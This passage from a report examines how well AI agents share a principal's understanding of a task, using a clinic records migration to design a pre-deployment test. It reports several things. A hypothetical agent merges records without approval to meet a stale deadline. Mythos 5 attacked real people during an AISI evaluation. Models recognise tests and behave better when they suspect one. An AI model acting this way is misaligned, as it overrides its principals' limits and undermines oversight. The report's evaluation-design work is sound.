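| No team model | no | no | no |

In the preliminary results, the user's knowledge affected scores the most. Scores were about 13% lower when the user's task model was incomplete, and about 22% lower when their model of the AI was also inaccurate. Scores differed by about 5% between versions of the AI, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. But when the AI pursued its own score, users took about eight seconds longer and looked up information about five more times.

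Users who understood the AI could therefore make up for its different aim by working harder. Those who didn't understand the AI, but whose AI worked for the team, put in less effort and did worse than users in the two-way group. They may have relied on it too much. Walsh (2023) concludes in her dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, that shared models make decisions faster and more accurate, one-way models have mixed effects, and two-way models help.

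The choice of score is only loosely a model of the user. An AI could maximise the team's score without representing its teammate at all, or understand its teammate perfectly and still maximise its own score. For the clinic, the experiment is better evidence of what happens when an agent has a different goal than of what happens when it misunderstands one. The small effect on scores is also less reassuring than it seems, because the users were there to compensate, whereas the manager will be asleep.

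An earlier experiment in the series asked people to judge how well an AI had done on a map-based task. Their judgements were accurate on average, but they tended to sort the AI's performance into a few categories, such as good or bad. They were least accurate about no-go zones, the constraint with the lowest weight, and seldom clicked to look at them. Walsh and Feigh suggest that people may have assumed they could ignore this constraint. A manager who reviewed an agent's work in the same way would be most likely to miss faults in the requirement she had ranked lowest.

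### Checking that the other party has understood

People can repair a shared understanding as they work, so they don't usually have to get it right before they start. They confirm what they have heard, ask "which one?" and correct each other until they understand well enough for their purpose. In 1991, Clark and Brennan called this process grounding. They called its product common ground, meaning what both parties know and know that they share.

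Language models produce fewer acts of grounding than people do and seem to presume that common ground already exists, according to Lindley and colleagues' summary of a study by Shaikh and colleagues (2024). Shaikh and colleagues had models write turns in existing conversations and compared them with the turns people had written. An agent that replies "Understood, I'll protect the records and finish by Monday" has only repeated the instruction, though it may sound as if it has checked its understanding.

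*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested grounding in a task that requires it. A helper sees a pattern of four pieces, and a worker with 24 pieces, many of them alike, must recreate it from the helper's messages. Forty people each did a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, an older model, as their partner. Half the people were helpers and the other half workers. In half the pairs, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board after each move.

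Pairs with this shared view exactly recreated significantly more patterns. Neither group improved over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept coming up and the partners could have agreed on names for them.

In earlier studies, human pairs without a shared view made up for it by talking more. But when people worked with GPT-4.1 without a shared view, the pairs used about as many words as the pairs with a shared view, and made fewer clarifications and repairs. In the message logs, one person asked whether a piece was in the right place, and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, and had to repeat the correction when the same piece appeared in the next puzzle. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because the model didn't build on their questions.

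People adopted some of the model's language. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, its software needed an identification number for each piece, and many helpers began using these numbers too. The model kept using its own long descriptions and adopted few of the helpers' descriptions. A shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence of shared understanding, particularly if only one side has adapted.

The benchmark assesses understanding from the finished pattern and the conversation, without eliciting either party's model of the task. This does at least test the AI's side, because a worker that misunderstands puts the wrong piece on the board. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the pairs without a shared view were in much the same position as the manager on Saturday night. She can't see which records the agent is merging, so her chance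 of catching a mistake depends on one of them raising it.

### Who asks, and about what

Developers can train models to check more often. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which models adapted to do more grounding collaborated better with people. A team can also build questions into its work. Lindley and colleagues observed scientists who had an agent ask them structured questions, one at a time, before it wrote any analysis code. Three members of the team gave three different answers to one question. The scientists had to settle choices they might otherwise have left unspoken, and came away with a clearer idea of what they agreed on among themselves.

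The content of an AI's clarifying questions matters as well as their number. Lindley and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes resolve an ambiguity in wording but miss a deeper disagreement about the task. The clinic's agent might ask whether a merged record should keep the older or the newer reference number, but never ask what to do when two records list different allergies. If the agent were scored on how many clarifying questions it asked, the question about reference numbers would still raise its score.

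Corti and Gillespie (2016) found that people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. So if the agent's summary of the plan on Friday is slightly wrong, the manager may not correct it, even though she would have corrected a colleague.

### Predicting what a partner is thinking

An agent that can't ask has to infer what its principal would want. Existing records of teamwork are of limited use for testing this inference, because they contain what people said and did but seldom what they were thinking. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of data in *Humans' ALMANAC*. They had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, communicating by text. In this task, a guide has a map with a route on it, and a follower has to draw the same route using the guide's messages. In 13 pairs, the guide could watch the follower draw.

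The system paused each pair when the route was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and asked both people what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and what they themselves were doing. Afterwards, they reviewed their own actions and answered the same questions about each one, with screenshots and their earlier answers as reminders. This produced records of what people remembered thinking during 2,987 actions.

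Guides and followers reported more alignment when the guide could see the drawing, so seeing it apparently made them feel that they understood each other better. Their routes were no more accurate, however, scoring 0.65 on average compared with 0.67 for the other pairs.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether six language models could predict these reports. The models received a profile of the person, the actions so far and the person's earlier reports. The table gives the results for GPT-5.5, with a range for the two viewing conditions. The last column shows how often people chose the most common answer in an average test session, which is roughly the score a model would get by always giving that answer.

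| What the model predicted | Correct for guides | Correct for followers | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How clear the team's goal was | 35–41% | 68–72% | 57% |
| Whether the partner had understood | 36–37% | 70–75% | 65% |
| The person's reason for acting | 29–32% | 59–60% | 42% |

The model did somewhat better than this simple rule for followers but appears to have done worse for guides, although the most common answers may differ between the two roles. The other models also had difficulty with guides. A small model trained on the dataset predicted the followers' view of the team's goal 81% to 88% of the time, but the guides' only 37% to 51%. The dataset's averages imply only six test sessions, so the exact figures could easily change with more data.

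The gap between the roles matters for the clinic because the manager is in the guide's position. She knows what she wants done and puts only part of it into messages. A guide's thinking is harder to predict than a follower's because much of the guide's planning is never written down, while a follower mostly responds to instructions that the model can read. An agent that infers the manager's intentions from her messages therefore has the harder prediction to make.

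ALMANAC had models predict what people were thinking, but it didn't elicit the models' own understanding of the task. A model could predict people's thoughts well and then draw a different route, and a follower can draw the right route without knowing why the guide chose it. Knowing what people were thinking also added little to predictions of what they would do. When GPT-5.5 received a follower's actual report of their thinking, its accuracy in predicting the type of their next action rose by about two percentage points, from 56% to 58% with a shared view and from 59% to 61% without one.

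### When a written goal changes its meaning

Suppose the agent asks good questions on Friday and the manager answers them all. On Saturday afternoon, the clinic's landlord tells her that the heating has failed and the building will stay closed until Wednesday. There is no longer any reason to hurry, but the agent's instructions still include "Finish by Monday." That night, to meet the deadline, the agent merges the 300 doubtful pairs without approval.

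Lindley and colleagues argue that this is a general problem in long projects with AI agents. Goals, plans and specifications stay in files that people and agents can both read, while events change what they mean for the work. The researchers call a team's ability to keep a workable basis for acting together "coordination continuity", and they describe how it comes and goes as a cycle:

- **Build:** the parties establish enough common understanding to begin, as the manager and the agent do on Friday.
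- **Act:** they work on that basis, and the work itself changes the situation.
- **Drift:** their interpretations move apart, often without anyone noticing.
- **Rebuild:** they renew enough of their understanding to take the next step.

The stages can overlap, and drift isn't always harmful. If the manager comes to think of the migration as a chance to tidy the billing codes while the agent still sees it as a transfer of records, the difference may never affect what they do. It becomes a problem when it leads to incompatible actions. People can also rebuild a shared understanding without agreeing about everything, provided they know how their differences affect what happens next.

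The argument draws on three cases. The first is the team of scientists whose agent asked them questions, four of whom took part in the study. The scientists discussed their reasons around the agent's screen, but much of that discussion never entered the files the agent used. When one person passed the agent's analysis to another, the files often showed what the agent had done but not why. The second is the machine-learning team whose members found that they had understood the same objective differently. They resolved such differences in their regular meetings but did little to resolve them between meetings, and their use of agents increased the amount of work that nobody fully understood.

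The third case is the researchers' own workplace, where they kept goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings in a shared repository. Their agents consulted the written goals first, but the team often changed its thinking in meetings and in conversations with agents without updating those goals. An agent could therefore follow its instructions faithfully and still work towards a goal the team no longer had. The agents could also read the transcripts, but there were so many that it was hard to know which ones an agent had taken into account.

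More documentation may not solve this. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents files of background information raised the cost of running them and didn't generally improve their success. Someone still has to work out whether a written goal is current, whether a later decision has replaced it and whether everyone accepts it. Constantly checking all this would take too much effort, so Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating on "consequential moments", when an action depends on something whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. That would mean checking before merging the doubtful records to meet Monday's deadline, but not before renaming a temporary file.

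A similarity score from Friday couldn't reveal the problem with the deadline, since the manager and the agent agreed about it then. A new score on Saturday might show that they now differed, but not how. *Are you with me?* criticises the usual measures of shared mental models because they give one overall figure, mostly after the event, and don't separate different kinds of mismatch. Its categories include false beliefs, contradictions and omissions. These call for different remedies. If the agent hasn't heard about the heating, one message will correct the mismatch, but if it has heard and still treats Monday as fixed, the manager needs to explain what the deadline was for.

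The evidence for the cycle is suggestive at best. It comes from two small qualitative studies, which the researchers analysed with help from AI, and from their own experience, which they recorded partly through reflections guided by agents. The researchers got the idea from these cases, so the cases can't also test it, and nobody has yet used the framework to predict where a team's understanding will fail. The teams also worked over several months, so their shared understanding had far more time to drift than it would over a weekend. But they could rebuild it in regular meetings, whereas the clinic's manager may not speak to her agent again until the records have been merged.

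## How could a test before deployment be built, and what would make it fail?

If the manager won't speak to the agent until it has merged the records, she has to find any misunderstanding before the weekend. Even a capable agent may have one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on some of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On an open-ended research task, it also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

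The procedure proposed for the clinic combines parts from research on teams and on AI. Nobody appears to have tried them together, so there is no evidence yet that passing the test predicts that the weekend will go well.

### Start with three separate lists

The manager, the agent and an outside expert who has migrated records at other clinics each list what matters in the task, without seeing the other lists. The agent gets one sentence about the job but not the brief, meaning the manager's full instructions, so its list shows what it thinks of unprompted. Part of the comparison might look like this:

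| Concept | Manager | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep bookings running | listed | listed | listed |
| Ask before deleting | listed | – | listed |
| Check that the backup can be restored | – | listed | listed |
| Catch laboratory results that arrive overnight | – | – | listed |

The agent hasn't read the brief yet, so its omission of approval isn't a disaster, but the manager now knows that she can't leave approval to common sense. She should also thank the agent for the point about the backup. In the last row, the laboratory sends results to the old system every night, and any that arrive after the agent has copied the tables will go missing. An expert is needed because comparing only the manager's list with the agent's would not have revealed this gap.

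### Ask in several ways

*Team mental models* describes an industrial case in which researchers chose a method by asking whether it suited the problem, was practical for the participants and had a theoretical justification. At the clinic, no single exercise is both suited to the problem and practical, so the manager could do several. She could sort all the pooled concepts but rate pairs of only the eight that matter most. She would then put the steps in order and rank the goals, both with and without time pressure. The agent and the expert would do the same exercises separately.

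The agent should answer several wordings of each question. Kaplan (2026) does this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures whether a model's tendencies have changed after an update or further training. He writes six versions of most questions. Because the answers to these versions tend to be similar, he treats them as one piece of evidence, so 180 prompts count as 30 questions. If the clinic agent's rating for merging and asking jumps from 2 to 6 when the wording changes, either the agent has no settled view of how the two relate or the question is unclear.

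Two more of Kaplan's checks would suit the manager. The first is a null test, in which he compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. If the agent's agreement with the manager varies between 0.58 and 0.66 when nothing has changed, a rise from 0.62 to 0.65 after she rewrites the brief may also be noise.

The second check is to introduce a fault of known size. Kaplan trained models on medical advice with a chosen share of harmful examples and tested whether his questions detected the change. The manager could give a separate copy of the agent a brief in which the deadline overrides approval. If the copy's answers look the same as the original's, her test can't detect the misunderstanding she fears most, and she needs better questions.

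### Try some decisions, then correct the brief

The ranking an agent states may differ from the one it acts on, so the manager also needs trial decisions. She should choose decisions where her priorities and plausible alternatives would lead to different answers, write down her own answers first, and have the agent carry out at least some of the decisions on copies of the records.

The manager could also predict the agent's answers before looking at them. Cooke and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Jenkins and Rentsch, which found that how accurately team members understood a teammate's view predicted the team's effectiveness better than how similar their views were. She learns something about how the agent works from each wrong prediction, even if the agent's answer is acceptable.

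She then goes through the differences with the agent. Suppose it merged two records with different allergies because the brief told it to merge duplicates. She adds that two records with conflicting medical details don't count as duplicates until she has approved the match. The next round needs new cases, such as two records with different blood groups, because the agent could pass a repeated allergy question from memory. An agent that has learned only the allergy example will fail the new cases.

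### Is 0.62 a good score?

A score needs two reference points, a ceiling and a baseline. The ceiling is how well the manager's ratings agree with her own a week later. The baseline is how well the agent's ratings, made while it works from her brief, agree with those of another clinic's manager who wrote a different brief. Here are some invented results for the 28 pairs:

| Comparison | Correlation |
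|---|---|
| The manager and herself a week later (ceiling) | 0.80 |
| The agent and the manager | 0.62 |
| The agent and the other clinic's manager (baseline) | 0.58 |

The agent scores 0.62 for agreement with its principal, out of a possible 0.80. It scores 0.58 with someone whose instructions it has never seen, so nearly all of the agreement is about clinics in general. The agent has covered only (0.62 − 0.58)/(0.80 − 0.58), or 18%, of the distance from that baseline to the ceiling.

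Even that 18% could be noise. The usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.62 from 28 independent ratings runs from about 0.32 to 0.81, which includes both reference points, and these ratings aren't even independent. So the manager couldn't conclude that the agent has learned anything about her in particular.

The ceiling of 0.80 is invented, but it is plausible for this sort of question. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (Heyman and Heyman, 2023) cites earlier research by Barsalou in which people rated how typical things were of a category, such as an apple of fruit. When the same people repeated the ratings, their two sets of answers correlated at about 0.92 after an hour, 0.87 after a day and 0.80 after one to four weeks. If the manager repeated the exercise after lunch, she might partly remember her earlier answers, which would make the ceiling too high.

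Each exercise needs its own ceiling, because people repeat their answers more consistently on some exercises than on others. *Perceived Causal Problem Networks* asked people which of their emotional and behavioural problems caused which others, then asked again immediately. Their two sets of answers about individual causes correlated at only 0.53 on average, while their answers about which problems were most influential correlated at 0.81. An agent whose causal map correlated at 0.50 with the manager's might therefore be doing about as well as anyone could.

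An agent could score above the ceiling, because the ceiling reflects the manager's carelessness on both occasions. If her ratings are a settled view plus random error, an agent that reproduced the settled view perfectly would correlate with either set at √0.80, or about 0.89.

Research on digital twins, which are AI systems that imitate a specific person, already uses people's own consistency as a reference. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes agents built from interviews and surveys that reproduced people's answers to a social survey 86% as often as people reproduced their own. On the same scale, the clinic's agent scores 78% with its manager and 73% with a stranger. The manager's score shows little about whether the AI has captured the individual unless it is compared with the stranger's.

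Digital twins do less well in the few studies that compare them with a baseline. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the text people wrote was only slightly closer to their own twin's than to that of a randomly chosen person's twin. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had four models answer a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on the users' posts. They compared these answers with ones the models gave without seeing the posts, and with random answers distributed like the general population's. Seeing the posts didn't consistently help, and the models did best for people with average personalities. The models were old, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Still, a manager with unusual priorities has more reason to worry than a typical one, and her test should cover whatever is unusual about those priorities.

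The baseline works only if the two managers disagree enough. If their ratings correlated at 0.78, an agent that answered exactly as our manager does would still score about 0.78 with the other manager, so a small gap between the agent's two scores would mean nothing. The clinic should look for a second manager whose situation is different, such as one with staff on duty all weekend, and focus most on the pairs that the two managers rate differently.

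### One mistake can outweigh the rest

Suppose two agents each make 40 trial decisions. The first matches the manager on 39, or 98%, but its one mistake is to merge two records with different allergies without asking first. The second matches her on 34, or 85%, and its six mistakes are all unnecessary questions about harmless changes. The second agent would be irritating to work with, but the first could mix up the medical histories of ten patients before Monday if five of the 300 doubtful pairs are records of different people.

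Giving the merge extra weight in the average doesn't fix this. If an unapproved merge counted as ten mistakes, the first agent would still score about 80%, and adding 400 easy questions would bring it back up to 98%. The manager should instead write a short list of critical requirements and treat a failure on any of them as a reason to stop, whatever the average. For example:

- ask before merging doubtful records
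- turn on the log before editing anything
- keep patient details inside authorised systems
- leave the old database intact until staff have checked the new one.

She has to write the list before she sees any results, or she may be tempted to excuse a failure by an agent she likes. The list also has to be short, because if she marks every preference as critical, every agent will fail and she will start ignoring the failures.

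Passing the test proves less than failing it. If the agent asks first in all 60 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence, or about 15 unapproved merges over 300 pairs. Getting that upper limit down to one merge would take around 900 trials without a failure. It would be much easier to change the agent's permissions so that it can't delete a record without the manager's approval, and to use the test for judgments that software can't enforce.

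### What everyone forgot

A score can't reveal a requirement that nobody listed. Cooke and colleagues make a similar point about teams, using the example of a flight crew who all know how to take off but not how to land. The expert's list makes such gaps less likely, and comparing it with the manager's list also gives a rough idea of how many remain.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish from one catch, then count how many in a second catch have marks. If the manager lists ten concepts, the expert lists twelve, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 12/6, or 20. Between them they have named 16, so about four are missing. Four is probably an underestimate, because the calculation assumes that every concept is equally easy to think of. Both people will think of the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the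 estimate smaller. If only two or three concepts appeared on both lists, the clinic should find another expert before testing anything.

### A mistaken or undecided manager

Suppose the manager believes that the new system keeps deleted records for 30 days, when in fact it erases them at once. An agent that has read this in her brief will share the mistake. The expert's answers help to separate the possibilities:

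| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent differs from the other two | The agent has misunderstood | Correct the brief |
| The manager differs from the other two | The manager may be mistaken | Check the facts |
| The expert differs from the other two | The manager and the agent share a mistake, or this clinic is unusual | Check the facts |
| All three differ | The question is ambiguous | Reword it |

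This works only for facts. On priorities the manager's own view remains the standard, even if the expert disagrees.

Cases that the principal decides differently a week later shouldn't count towards the agent's score, but the brief still has to cover them. If she still can't decide after thinking it over, she can tell the agent to leave those records alone until it has contacted her.

### When several people are in charge

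The clinic may also have a senior doctor and an owner whose wishes count. Suppose the agent's ratings correlate at 0.74 with the manager's, 0.70 with the doctor's and 0.21 with the owner's. The average, 0.55, understates the agent's agreement with the manager and the doctor and overstates its agreement with the owner.

Cooke and colleagues recommend against averaging across people who differ a lot, and suggest taking the lowest or highest value instead. They cite a study in which the best predictor of a team's performance was the lowest agreement between any two members. That study was about teammates, so it applies to an agent with several principals only by analogy. Still, the lowest figure, 0.21, would at least give the manager a reason to talk to the owner.

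Averaging the principals' own answers would be worse. If the doctor would delay opening by 48 hours to check every doubtful pair and the owner wouldn't delay at all, the average is a 24-hour delay, which neither wants.

It may help to give each person authority over part of the task. Cooke and colleagues show how to score a pilot and a navigator against different expert networks, because the two roles need different knowledge of the same concepts. The clinic could use the doctor's answers as the standard for allergies and the manager's for bookings. But the 300 pairs involve both safety and the deadline. If the doctor and the owner both claim authority over those pairs, they have to settle it between themselves before anyone can say whether the agent is right.

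### Repeating the brief

An agent whose brief says "ask before deleting" can answer perfectly about approval in rating, ranking and sorting tasks by copying the brief. The manager can make copying harder by writing down 20 decisions she has made about records, putting ten in the brief and keeping the other ten for the test. To get the hidden ten right, the agent has to work out what the first ten have in common.

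Even an agent that judges the particular case correctly may act against that judgment. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often carried out the attack in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. The critical requirements therefore need trials in which the agent can break them, run on copied records with no access to the clinic's real systems.

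### Recognising the test

An agent may also realise it is taking a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. An agent may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

In December 2026, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

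An agent may suspect a test without changing its behavior, but if it does behave more carefully as a result, passing is much weaker evidence that it is careful in general. Suppose half of all agents are careful and would pass the manager's test 95% of the time. The other half are careless and would pass 20% of the time if they didn't suspect a test. An agent that passes then has an 83% chance of being careful. But if careless agents suspect a test 96% of the time and always behave like careful agents when they do, they will pass 92% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that an agent is careful only from 50% to 51%.

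The true value of a pass could be anywhere between these extremes, and the 96% figure isn't enough to determine where. The manager needs to know the model's evaluation invariance, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines as how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. The essay criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognised tests but little about how much this changed its behaviour, or in which direction.

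The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. Kaplan cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment with one task, and its author calls it very tentative, but the manager could copy the method. If her agent asks for approval more often when the prompt mentions a test, she should trust its good behaviour less. If the line makes no difference, the agent may be consistent, or it may have guessed that it was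 being tested both times.

Telling the agent that the rehearsal is real probably won't help. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that such statements didn't effectively convince models, because the style of the prompts could still reveal the test.

A better approach is to remove clues that appear only in the rehearsal. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to merge conflicting allergy records at midnight might look like a test even on the real Saturday. The agent would then be equally suspicious in the rehearsal and at work, so the rehearsal would still be a fair guide. But a database with 40 patients, all called "Test Patient", would raise suspicion only in the rehearsal. The clinic should use a full-sized copy of its database with realistic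 invented names.

The manager can also compare how often the agent mentions being tested in rehearsals and in ordinary work. Beam's developers made this comparison for their model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A much higher rate in rehearsals suggests that they look artificial, but a low rate doesn't show that the agent is unaware, as the developers acknowledge. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers examined the internal activity of six models and could use it to distinguish tests from real use to some extent in all of them. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

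A failed test is still evidence that an agent is careless. With the invented figures above, an agent that fails has a 94% chance of being careless if careless agents never suspect a test, and about a 62% chance if they nearly always suspect one. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. So the manager should act on a failure even if the agent says it knew the records were copies.

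### What it costs

The manager's time is the main expense. A rough estimate for one round:

| Activity | Manager's time |
|---|---|
| Listing concepts and comparing the lists | 45 minutes |
| Sorting, rating, ordering and ranking, twice | 60 minutes |
| Answering 40 trial decisions, twice | 80 minutes |
| Discussing differences and correcting the brief | 60 minutes |
| Checking the agent's answers to new cases | 30 minutes |

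That comes to a little over four and a half hours. The expert and the other clinic's manager would need one or two hours each. Because the manager has to repeat her answers a week later, the clinic must start at least two weeks before the migration.

Collecting the agent's written answers takes little effort by comparison, even though asking each question separately multiplies the number of requests. The 60-item questionnaire that Di Cursi and colleagues used would take 60 requests per person instead of one. Rehearsals take more time and effort, because the agent has to do hours of real work each time and someone has to build a safe copy of the system.

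For a single weekend's work, a clinic might reasonably just block deletions and test the critical requirements. The full procedure makes more sense for an agent that will handle records for years, or for a supplier serving many clinics. A supplier could reuse the concept list, the rehearsal system and most of the trial decisions, but each manager would still have to give her own answers.

### When to test again

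A test result applies only to the version of the agent and the brief that were tested. Companies can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Changing how much the model reasons before it answers can also matter. When Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the clinic tests the agent with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money, the test no longer applies.

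The manager should test again after any of these events:

- the supplier updates or retrains the model, or changes its reasoning setting
- the agent gets new tools or permissions
- someone rewrites the brief, or a different person takes charge
- circumstances change what a goal means, as when the building stays closed on Monday
- the agent does something in real work that the test didn't predict.

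She needn't repeat everything each time. She could start with the critical requirements and a few of the other questions, in new wordings, and compare the results with the variation she found in the null test. She should look at each kind of question separately. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's study, his overall score across seven dimensions didn't change, even though two of them clearly shifted. An agent that had become more careful about costs and less careful about approval could get the same total as before.
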